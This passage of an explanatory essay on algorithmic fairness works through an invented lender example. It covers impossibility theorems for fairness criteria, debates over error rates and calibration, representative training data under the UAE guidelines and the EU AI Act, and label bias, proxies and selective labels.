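The lender could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 10%, but it would then have to refuse most of the people in that group with a score of 85%. Its true positive rate for group A would drop from 90% to about 52%, and it would refuse nearly 2,300 more creditworthy people. A better model could reduce bad loans to group A without refusing so many good borrowers, but changing the threshold doesn't improve the model.

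### The general theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.

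They showed that a scoring system can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

The proof is short enough to run on the loan example. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to the number of people in it who would repay, since 100 people with a score of 85% contribute 85 to the total and include 85 who would repay. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would not, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. Then:

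- Group A: 2,000x + 6,000y = 6,000
- Group B: 1,000x + 1,000y = 1,000

The second equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the first gives x = 0, so y = 1. Everybody who would default must have a score of 0% and everybody who would repay a score of 100%, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would describe the same line and many other solutions would exist. The lender's real scores are calibrated but imperfect, so they must violate at least one other criterion. People who would repay have similar average scores in both groups, 86% in group A and 85% in group B, but people who would default average 41% in group A and only 16% in group B.

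Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody predicts loan repayment perfectly. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions, but a lender could do so by giving everyone the same score, which is useless for deciding who gets a loan. The theorem also applies to a loan officer's estimates of each applicant's chances, so replacing the software with a person would not avoid the conflict.

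*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) finds similar conflicts beyond error rates, when fairness concerns how much a scarce resource benefits each group. For example, a city with too few places in supported housing might compare how much each group gains over receiving nothing, or how close each group comes to the best help it could have received. A policy can be equal on one comparison and unequal on the other, even though both seem to measure whether the city serves the groups equally well.

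### Settling for roughly equal

Most people would not demand exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed groups to differ by up to five percentage points in false positive rate, false negative rate and precision. They found that models could stay within this margin on all three when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases by 20.

They checked this on five real datasets, on subjects such as exam results, loan defaults and diabetes. For each combination of outcome and grouping, a solver looked for a set of people whose selection would keep all three measures within the margin. It failed completely in only 3 of 32 cases. The size of the gap in base rates between groups did not reliably predict whether the solver would succeed. For German exam results among rural and urban students in Ukraine, the gap was 18 points and the solver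 found nothing. For travel time among racial groups in New York, the gap was nearly 21 points, but the solver succeeded for selections of up to 55% of the people. Base rates near 50% seem to make it easier to keep all three measures within the margin.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem: a system that nearly meets the three conditions must have nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. This is compatible with the findings of Bell and colleagues, because the theorem concerns what happens as the margin shrinks towards zero. With a margin of five points, base rates can still differ substantially while predictions remain well short of perfect.

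The invented lender does not have that room at its present accuracy. Its false positive rate for group A is 30%, so group B's would have to be at least 25%. Group B's precision could then be at most 79%, which is 11 points below group A's. A much better model might approve only 10% of the defaulters in group A and 5% of those in group B, while still approving 90% of the creditworthy people in each. All three measures would then fit within the margin. A more accurate model can therefore ease the conflict, even if it is far from perfect.

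However, Bell and colleagues showed only that suitable models exist, and left finding them as an open problem. Their solver chose people using the recorded outcomes, which a lender doesn't have when it makes its decisions. They also showed that dividing people more finely, for instance by race and sex together, tends to widen the gaps in base rates and leave fewer solutions. Ferrara's warning about small groups also applies. With only 100 would-be defaulters in a group, a measured false positive rate of 10% could easily be six points too high or too low, so nobody could confirm that it was within a five-point margin.

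### People, coins and rooms

A more radical response is that most of these criteria are not requirements of fairness, so their conflict doesn't matter. Hedden (2021) argues for this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, using an example in which nobody seems to be treated unfairly.

Each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The coins are weighted, and each has a label with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm must predict how each person's coin will land. It reads the label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

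| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

Every measure differs between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. The algorithm violates all of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden examines except calibration. This is because room B is full of people whose coins have nearly even odds, so their flips are harder to predict and the algorithm makes more mistakes. If the algorithm is fair, none of the ten criteria it violates can be necessary for fairness.

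Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example ignores how real predictions about a person often rely on data about other people. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a lender can't watch one applicant take out the same loan many times. They compare two car insurers, one that sets a driver's premium from her own record and one that sets it partly from how people of her age and sex drive. The second insurer fails to treat her as an individual, which they consider wrong unless something outweighs it, such as a large benefit to society. They suggest that even a large benefit might not be enough unless the harm from mistakes falls on the groups in proportion, a condition that a criterion such as equalized odds might express.

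This reply leaves open the possibility that some criterion is necessary, but it doesn't establish that any of them is. In a later summary, Hertweck (2023) accepts that Hedden's argument is correct and disputes only its relevance to machine learning. In a second version of Hedden's example, people again go to the rooms at random, but the algorithm predicts something like loan default from whatever features one chooses. Such an algorithm could have learned from thousands of other borrowers. Its error rates could still differ between the rooms, and it would be odd to accuse it of bias against people in room B.

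The better objection is that race and sex are not like rooms. Hedden himself admits that race, unlike a randomly assigned room, influences people's circumstances and has been the basis of oppression. If error rates differ between two random rooms, the sensible explanation is that one room happened to get more of the difficult cases. A gap between black and white defendants might instead be explained by past discrimination or bad data. Hedden accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness, so an auditor who agreed with him would still have reason to investigate COMPAS.

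The example doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement for fairness, but calibration alone doesn't make a system fair. The lender that gave everyone in group B a score of 50% was calibrated too. Calibration can also require a system to use group membership. In another of Hedden's cases, the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. The only calibrated method is to score people by their room. Hedden would keep calibration and drop the requirement that a system ignore group membership. Many people would find that harder to accept if the groups were races instead of rooms.

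### What the error rates are for

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were measuring different kinds of things. Equal precision matters for what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score. Fairness usually concerns what the judge then does, and error rates are more relevant to that.

Chouldechova analyses a simple rule that gives longer sentences to defendants rated higher risk. Suppose judges gave one year in prison to everyone rated low risk and three years to everyone rated higher risk. At the error rates ProPublica found, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about five months longer than white defendants who would not, even if the ratings were equally precise for both groups.

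Hellman recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. For COMPAS, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the program tended to err towards severity with black defendants and leniency with white defendants. For the lender, the ratio is 3 in group A and 1 in group B, so its mistakes in group A tend to be generous. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect that the data contain bias or that the system is making an earlier injustice worse, but not as unfair in itself.

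That caution is necessary because error rates can change even when the lender treats everyone as before. Suppose the lender runs an advertising campaign that brings in 1,000 more applicants from group B, none of whom could repay, and refuses them all. Group B's false positive rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the lender's ratio for that group falls from 1 to 0.5. Yet the lender has made the same decision about every original applicant, and the rate has fallen only because more people who could not repay have applied. Whether a lender met a rule requiring equal error rates would therefore depend partly on who happened to apply.

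Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the system more accurate, if necessary by letting it use race or sex to determine which other inputs it relies on. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black defendants. A program without access to race would have to give housing the same weight for everyone, and so would make avoidable mistakes.

### Changing the decision

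All of these responses assume that the decision itself stays the same. Another response to the theorem is to change what happens to people after the prediction, or to reduce the inequality that makes base rates differ.

A high-risk score can lead to help instead of prison. Chouldechova mentions a federal tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, that helps officials decide how to reduce a person's risk. If a high score brings drug treatment or help with finding work, someone wrongly scored as high-risk gets help he didn't strictly need, which is a much smaller wrong than an extra two years in prison. A lender could offer a small starter loan to people just below its threshold, so that a mistaken refusal would harm them less. These changes would leave the error rates unequal but make the errors less harmful.

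Hedden makes a related suggestion by comparing the problem with a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge simple and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, governments could leave a predictive algorithm unchanged and address the unfairness through reparations, criminal justice reform or changes to the tax system. Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the debate about making algorithms fair focuses on the wrong thing, because the algorithms' statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people".

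This is probably right about where the largest gains are. If members of group B earned as much as members of group A and repaid as often, the conflict would mostly disappear. But the lender can't make that happen, and it has 10,000 applications to decide now. The charge may also arrive without the tax cut ever following. A bank that used the need for social reform to defend unequal refusals would be using a true statement as an excuse. Support can also be scarce. If the county has 100 places in drug treatment and 500 people with high scores, it matters again who gets one by mistake.

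### What "provably fair" can require

If "provably fair" in the UAE guidelines meant fair by every common criterion, the lender could not comply. With base rates of 75% and 50%, it would have to predict repayment perfectly, and so would every competitor with the same applicants. Since none of them could meet the requirement, it would give them no reason to choose a better system over a worse one.

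The guidelines instead leave the choice of criterion to the organisation. The lender can then prove that its true positive rates and precision are equal for both groups, while a lawyer for the refused applicants proves from the same table that it approves group B at two-thirds the rate of group A. Both proofs are correct, and more mathematics would not settle which one matters. To justify its choice, the lender would have to rely mostly on its written explanation.

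That explanation is more valuable if the lender gives it before seeing its results. The lender can also work out much of the trade-off in advance. Given these applicants, a lender that promises equal true positive rates and equal precision is also committing to an impact ratio of 0.67, and it should have to justify that ratio too.

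## What makes training data representative

The comparisons so far used a complete table of 10,000 applicants. A real lender trains and tests its software on a sample, so any rate it reports for a group is an estimate. Under the UAE guidelines, data should represent the affected population "where possible", but the government doesn't define "representative". Statisticians have argued about the word since the 1890s, and two developers with very different datasets can both claim to have representative data.

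### A miniature, a full set or something fit for a use

The most familiar kind of representative sample is a miniature of the population, in which each group has the same share of the sample as of the population. A miniature of 500 applicants to the lender would have 400 people from group A and 100 from group B. Anders Kiaer, a Norwegian statistician, proposed samples of this kind to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, and some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Chasalow and Levy (2021) recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that Kiaer compared the sample and the population to a small barrel and a very large one. If scoops from both barrels have the same composition, one can draw conclusions about the large barrel by studying the small one.

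No sample can be a miniature of the population in every respect. One that matches the population on sex and on region may still have too few women from a particular region. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to assemble a congress that represents everybody on earth. One delegate could represent cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards, and the group finds that the only perfect congress is the whole world. Anyone who describes a dataset as a miniature should therefore name the traits on which it matches the population.

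Others call data representative when the data include enough people from every group, however small or large the group is. For the lender, this might mean 250 people from each group.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, compared miniatures with coverage samples by training models on US Census data to predict the incomes of people in California. Each sample had 31,306 records. The miniature matched the state's mix of age, sex and race, while one of the coverage samples favoured people whose records were unlike anyone else's. The model trained on the miniature was more accurate for Californians overall, with an average squared error about 5% lower. The model trained on the coverage sample cut the gap between the predicted incomes of white people and Native Americans, who made up only 0.9% of the data, by about a third. It also gave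 better predictions in 41 of the 50 other places tested (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico).

A smaller gap in predicted incomes is weak evidence of fairness by itself, because a model can narrow the gap by predicting badly. However, the coverage sample also did better on a measure that accounts for people's actual incomes, so the larger errors probably don't fully explain the improvement.

For some purposes, a sample needs neither the right proportions nor full coverage. To check whether its online form rejects names with an apostrophe, a lender needs only one applicant named O'Brien. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard conclude that a sample can be representative only for a particular purpose, and they want dataset makers to state that purpose, the target population and the sampling method. Common practice is less strict. Among 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading AI conference in 2021,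 61% appealed to coverage, 14% appealed to the idea of a sample as a miniature of the population, and 9% asserted that their data were representative without justifying it.

### Representative of whom?

In an example from the UAE government, a relief agency uses AI to analyse social media after a natural disaster and look for the communities in greatest need. Communities with few smartphones post less, so the data underrepresent them and they may get less attention.

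Suppose a disaster does the same damage to two villages of 1,000 households each. In the first village 80% of households have a smartphone, in the second 10%, and a tenth of the households with phones post about the disaster. The agency sees 80 posts from the first village and 10 from the second. Collecting posts for another week wouldn't correct the ratio. The posts may accurately represent the people who post, but the agency's job is to help everyone who lives there. In the UAE government's example, the agency also uses traditional methods, probably in-person visits, to find needy people elsewhere.

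The lender's training records similarly describe past borrowers, because only they have had a chance to repay, while its decisions concern present applicants. A third population is everyone eligible for a loan, including people who never applied because they expected a refusal. Suppose group B makes up 5% of past borrowers, 20% of applicants and 30% of eligible adults. A dataset with 5% of its records from group B is then a miniature of the past borrowers, but it has too few people from group B to be a miniature of the applicants or of eligible adults.

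The UAE government's definitions suggest that the relevant population is the applicants. The subject of an AI system is someone who uses it, is directly affected by it, or receives a service or recommendation from it. That is sensible for lending software, because only people who apply can be wrongly refused. For software that chooses who sees the lender's adverts, the harm to look for is being left out, so the affected population would have to include all eligible adults.

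Populations also change. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. According to Chasalow and Levy, the companies defended this with the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher death rates among black people. Activists replied that figures from just after slavery could not represent the future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of death rates. Newer data could have tested the activists' claim about the future, but not their claim about rights.

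Moving software to a new place causes the same difficulty. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a review of studies that trained clinical software on American patients. It found that 71% of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, while 34 states contributed no patients. A hospital in Montana would be unwise to rely on a developer's accuracy figures from Boston without testing the software on its own patients.

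### How many people a test needs

Suppose the lender wants to check that it approves creditworthy people from both groups at the same rate. It picks 500 applicants for a test and lends to all of them, because it can't learn whether an applicant would have repaid if it refuses the loan. This is expensive, so the lender wants to learn as much as possible from each applicant.

If p is a group's true positive rate and n is the number of people in the sample from that group who would repay, the margin of error for the gap between the groups is approximately

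1.96 × √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B].

The factor 1.96 sets the margin so that about 95% of samples would give an estimate within that distance of the true gap. Both true positive rates are 90%, so p(1 − p) is 0.09. The two ways of choosing 500 people compare as follows:

| | In proportion | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: people sampled | 400 | 250 |
| Group A: would repay, on average | 300 | about 188 |
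| Group B: people sampled | 100 | 250 |
| Group B: would repay, on average | 50 | 125 |
| Margin of error for the gap | 9.0 points | 6.8 points |

With the proportional sample, the lender could find no gap when the true gap was eight points. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 creditworthy people from group B. Sampling equal numbers from each group reduces the margin of error by a quarter with the same number of loans. To measure the gap to within five points, the margin that Bell and colleagues allowed, the lender would need about 1,600 people in a proportional sample or about 920 in a sample with equal numbers.

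A sample with equal numbers from each group misrepresents the applicants as a whole. Only 62.5% of the people in it would repay, compared with 70% of all applicants, so software trained on it could score people too low on average. The lender can correct this with weights, counting each sampled person from group A as 32 applicants and each person from group B as 8, which brings the repayment rate back to 70%.

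In 1934, Jerzy Neyman, who helped found modern sampling theory, preferred the term "representative method" to "representative sample". Chasalow and Levy point out that, on this view, a sample with the wrong proportions can still come from a representative method if the statistician knows each person's chance of selection and can weight the results accordingly. The lender's sample of 250 people from each group qualifies if the lender draws them at random within each group. A sample of volunteers doesn't qualify, even if it closely matches the population, because nobody knows how likely each person was to volunteer.

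### Rare traits and combinations of traits

Proportional sampling fails for very small groups because it includes too few of their members. If 1% of applicants have some trait and half of those would repay, a sample of 500 will contain about five people with the trait, of whom perhaps two or three would repay. With two such people, the measured true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. To get 50 creditworthy people with the trait, the lender would need a proportional sample of 10,000, its entire pool of applicants, so it would do better to look for such people deliberately.

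Even large groups quickly become small when divided by several traits. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard divided people by two sexes, three age bands and nine racial categories, which gave 54 groups. They used only three traits to keep the groups from becoming too small. If the lender's 500 people were spread evenly across 54 groups, each group would have about nine. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, more than there are people in the sample.

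Disabled people are even harder to represent in training data, because they may have very little in common besides the label. If 15% of applicants are disabled, a sample of 500 would include about 75 disabled people. One might have long gaps in his employment because of a chronic illness, another might have unusually high spending on care, and a third might have an ordinary-looking file. Software learns from patterns that recur across many people, and it learns by reducing its total error, which barely changes when it gets one very unusual person right. It can therefore learn very little about any of the disabled people in a dataset, even when their share is correct.

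The UAE government describes a border camera that might mistake the tic of a traveller with Tourette syndrome for suspicious behaviour. It suggests that updating the data after the first such case would prevent the same mistake on his later visits. This might work for him, but tics vary widely, and the camera could still stop the next traveller with Tourette syndrome. Sampling people with unusual records, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard did, would help only if a person's disability made his record unusual. For people this far from any average, an officer with the authority to overrule the camera would probably help more than additional recordings.

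### "Sufficiently representative" in the AI Act

The European Union has made representative data a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many of those used in credit, employment, education and welfare. The requirement is in Article 10(3) of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the law as lawmakers amended it in July 2026. The important phrases are these:

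- "Training, validation and testing data sets". Developers use training data to fit the model, validation data to tune it and testing data to check the result. The duty covers all three. If a system involves no training, it covers only the testing data.
- "Relevant, sufficiently representative". The Act gives no minimum number of people and does not choose between a miniature and coverage.
- "To the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The qualification applies to errors and gaps. It comes after the words about representativeness and does not soften them.
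- "In view of the intended purpose". The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells or uses it under its own name, defines this purpose in its instructions and sales material.
- "Appropriate statistical properties". Where applicable, the data must have these for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

A European provider can excuse a few missing fields by showing that it did its best, but it can't excuse unrepresentative data this way and has to rely on the word "sufficiently" instead. The UAE guidelines are more lenient because their "where possible" applies to both accuracy and representativeness.

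Article 9 of the Act helps to define "sufficiently" by requiring providers to test their systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. If the lender has promised that its true positive rates will differ by no more than five points, a test sample with a margin of error of nine points is surely not sufficient. The same sample might be enough to detect a gap of 30 points. This connection isn't explicit in the Act, but without it providers could decide for themselves what "sufficiently" means.

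Article 10(3) also allows datasets to meet the standard in combination. The lender could therefore train its model on a sample that mirrors the population and test it on equal numbers from each group. Under Article 10(4), the data must also take account of the place and setting in which the provider intends the system to work, as far as the purpose requires. However, a provider can reduce the data it needs by defining the purpose narrowly. A firm that sells a scoring model only for salaried applicants in Germany needs no data on Portuguese freelancers, even if a bank in Lisbon later uses the model on them. Article 10 also separately requires providers to examine their data for bias and reduce any they find.

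None of this binds the lender yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to credit and employment systems from August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, one reason for the postponement was that the technical standards weren't ready.

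The law presumes that a provider who follows one of these standards, once it is officially published, complies with the corresponding requirement. In May 2023 the Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished only one, on quality management. The standard most relevant to Article 10(3), draft prEN 18284, is meant to define ways of measuring representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN.

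A companion draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, reports that the draft would make providers identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and set their error tolerances before testing. Providers would still choose those tolerances, but a lender could not find a nine-point margin in testing and then declare it acceptable.

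The standards bodies are also under pressure to hurry. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that drafts which did well in public consultation could skip the formal vote, with any comments left for the next version. Consultation can still stop a draft. The one on quality management at first failed to win enough approval, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the bodies write these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because deciding how large a margin of error is tolerable involves a judgement about fairness as well as a technical one.

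ETSI, another European standards body, has published 18 measures of data quality. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that tests of these measures on real datasets found gender bias. Developers can use the measures now, but doing so does not give them the presumption of compliance under the AI Act.

### Groups that nobody records

All of these tests assume that the lender knows who belongs to group B, but often it doesn't. The GDPR forbids organisations to process data about ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and some other matters unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so a European lender can compare men with women more easily than disabled people with non-disabled people. In the United States, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants for car loans or credit cards about their race, but require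 many lenders to record it for mortgage applicants.

The lender could guess each applicant's group from surname and address, but wrong guesses may hide a real gap in approval rates. Suppose it guesses correctly for 80% of each group, and its mistakes are unrelated to whom it approves. It would put 1,600 people from group A and 1,600 from group B into its estimated group B. Of these 3,200 people it approves 2,000, or 62.5%. In its estimated group A, it approves 5,000 of 6,800, or 73.5%. The impact ratio appears to be 0.85, so the lender seems to pass the four-fifths rule even though the true ratio is 0.67.

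Article 4a, which the July 2026 amendment added to the AI Act, lets organisations use the protected data themselves to find and correct bias. The Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The new article also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. A lender that buys its scoring software can therefore use protected data to check the software for bias. Article 4a appears to be usable already, well before the high-risk duties begin, because it is one of the general provisions, which have applied since February 2025.

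The permission is exceptional and comes with strict conditions. The organisation may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not serve the same purpose effectively. It must limit access to authorised staff, record why it needed the data and protect them with measures such as replacing names with codes. It may not pass the data to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

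Some of these safeguards make checking harder. A lender that deletes the data after fixing a problem must collect them again to see whether the problem has returned. The ban on sharing seems to prevent the lender from giving the records to an outside auditor, although an auditor might be able to send a program for the lender to run. The article also gives the lender no power to make applicants answer, so if most people in group B leave the question about ethnicity blank, the lender will lack most of the data it is allowed to analyse for that group.

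The conditions are also difficult to turn into a procedure. Article 4a uses the phrases "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled". Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for the data standard, asked in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* in 2025 how anyone could standardise such phrases.

The Commission's draft had loosened "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, accepted that finding bias can require sensitive data but asked for the stricter wording back. They also wanted to limit the wider permission to use such data to cases in which bias could do serious harm.

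Lawmakers restored the phrase "strictly necessary" and limited the wider permission to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This second limit will rarely stop a lender, because almost any bias against an ethnic group in lending could lead to unlawful discrimination. The authorities' worry is still reasonable, because a file that lists which applicants are disabled could do a lot of damage if somebody stole it or used it to reject those applicants. Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop, "Please Don't Include Us", on such dangers.

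### Models trained on web text

Unlike a lender, which can at least count its applicants, a company that trains a large language model on web text can't list the people the model will affect, because customers will use it for purposes the company hasn't thought of. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states more generally that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

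It is unclear which population the text should match. A miniature of people who write online would give more weight to those who write a lot. A miniature of the model's users would change whenever the model became popular in another country. And many people appear on the web mainly in what others write about them, as benefit claimants do in newspaper articles. Coverage is more practical, at least for things one can count. A company can find out roughly how much of its text is in Yoruba, but not how much was written by disabled people.

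Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such, which the Act regulates in a separate chapter. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training content, but they have no equivalent duty to make it representative. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Providers can follow a code of practice, but this does not give them the presumption of compliance that following an official standard would.

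Article 10(3) is harder to apply when a bank builds a high-risk system on somebody else's language model. One could argue that it covers the web text used to train the model, since the system depends on that model. The bank would then have to vouch for an enormous collection of text it has never seen. The bank could reply that only its testing data must be representative, because it trained nothing itself. The Act doesn't clearly settle the point, but the bank could actually carry out a duty to test.

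Suppose the invented lender uses a language model to summarise the letters in which applicants explain their circumstances. Although the lender doesn't know whose writing the model was trained on, it knows who its 10,000 applicants are, so it can draw 250 letters at random from each group and have staff count how often the summary omits something in the applicant's favour. This would be a representative test of that one use. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend running a system without acting on its output first if the risks are high, and monitoring any system after launch. The lender would also need to repeat the test whenever the developer released a new version of the model.

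## Wrong labels, proxies and missing outcomes

A model can learn an unfair rule even from a dataset that perfectly matches the affected population. Suppose a company has complete records of everyone who applied for a job there, and its managers hired 40% of the qualified men but only 20% of the equally qualified women. A model trained to predict who gets hired will learn to prefer men, and ten times as many records would only make its estimates of the two hiring rates more precise. The company wants to know who would do the job well, but the label "hired" only records what managers decided. Proxies and missing outcomes can do similar harm even when every group is properly represented in the data.

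### Labels that measure the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients with the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients with their diagnoses, test results and bills.

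Black patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while white patients with the same score had 3.8. The software did not use race. Its label was each patient's total medical costs, and black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers mention likely reasons, including problems with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat black patients. The model correctly predicted lower costs for black patients, so it gave them lower scores than equally ill white patients.

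The scores were roughly calibrated for cost, so black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar bills. An auditor who compared the predictions only with the label would have found almost nothing wrong. More records of black patients wouldn't have helped, since they would have shown the same lower spending.

Changing the label helped. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models the same way, each on a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost cut this excess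 by 84%.

The study estimates that removing the bias would raise the black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker black patients based on their actual conditions, which no model can know in advance. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve. The new label is probably still imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file.

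Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with an expected 18.3% if it had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

In the UAE government's example of a biased system, a company trains a screening tool on data about its existing employees, most of whom share an ethnic background. The tool learns to filter applicants by name and nationality. The UAE government suggests that testing could have caught this, and that the company could have balanced the data or used only relevant fields. Balancing helps if the only problem is that the data includes too few good employees from other backgrounds. If managers also rated those employees unfairly low, the added records would contain the same unfair ratings. The records also cover only people the company hired, so the tool learns nothing about good applicants the company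 rejected.

Wrong labels are hard to detect because developers usually test a model on the same kind of records they used to train it. Suppose the invented lender had once lent to everyone, but its records wrongly listed 200 of the 1,000 good payers in group B as defaulters. A model trained on these records might refuse all 200 and approve 90% of the other 800. Its true positive rate for group B would be 90% according to the records, but the real rate would be 72% (720 out of 1,000).

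Experiments on breast scans produced an even larger drop. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), researchers deliberately mislabelled scans from one group, defined by scanner make. The model's true positive rate for that group was 90% when they set its threshold using correct labels, but 52% when they used the biased ones.

### How a model rebuilds group membership

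The company in the UAE example could delete name and nationality, but other fields would still carry some of the same information. Suppose the lender's file has five yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the applicant rents or has a prepaid phone. The answer to each is yes for 70% of group B and 30% of group A, and within each group the five answers are unrelated to one another. A single input is a poor guide to an applicant's group, since only 37% of applicants with a prepaid phone belong to group B. But about 336 people from group B and 19 from group A have a yes for all five, so 95% of the applicants with that combination belong to group B.

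If the labels are biased against group B, any formula that lowers the scores of people with this pattern will fit the labels better. Training will therefore produce such a formula, even if the model isn't designed to identify these people.

Suppose the lender deletes one of the five inputs. About 480 people from group B and 65 from group A match the pattern on the other four, so 88% of the people who match are still from group B. Each deletion removes only a little information about the group, and it may also remove useful information about repayment. Income is a proxy for group membership in many places, but a lender that ignored it would make many bad loans.

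Deleting a proxy works better when that field carries most of the information about the protected attribute. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, using a model that predicts income from US census records. Removing the field most closely tied to marital status greatly reduced the gaps between married and unmarried people. The records include a family relationship field with values such as "husband", so a single field probably carried most of the information about marital status. In an employment dataset whose inputs were much less predictive of race, removing the strongest proxy barely changed the results.

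Researchers can measure the strength of proxies by training a second program to guess the group from the inputs. The usual score, AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports scores from 0.64 to 0.99 across eleven combinations of medical images and patient traits.

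A high score affects who is harmed by bad labels, though it is not itself evidence of unfairness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied software that traces the outlines of objects in images. Mislabelling one group's images harmed mainly that group when the group could be identified from the images. Otherwise, the harm spread to everyone, and comparing the groups could miss it. Training the model to hide the group did no better than ordinary training.

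### People whose outcomes nobody sees

The lender sees repayments only from people it approved, so it can calculate precision but not true positive rates, which also depend on the 700 creditworthy people it refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

If r is the number of refused people who would have repaid, the true positive rates are:

- Group A: 5,400 / (5,400 + r), where r could be anything from 0 to 2,000
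- Group B: 900 / (900 + r), where r could be anything from 0 to 1,000

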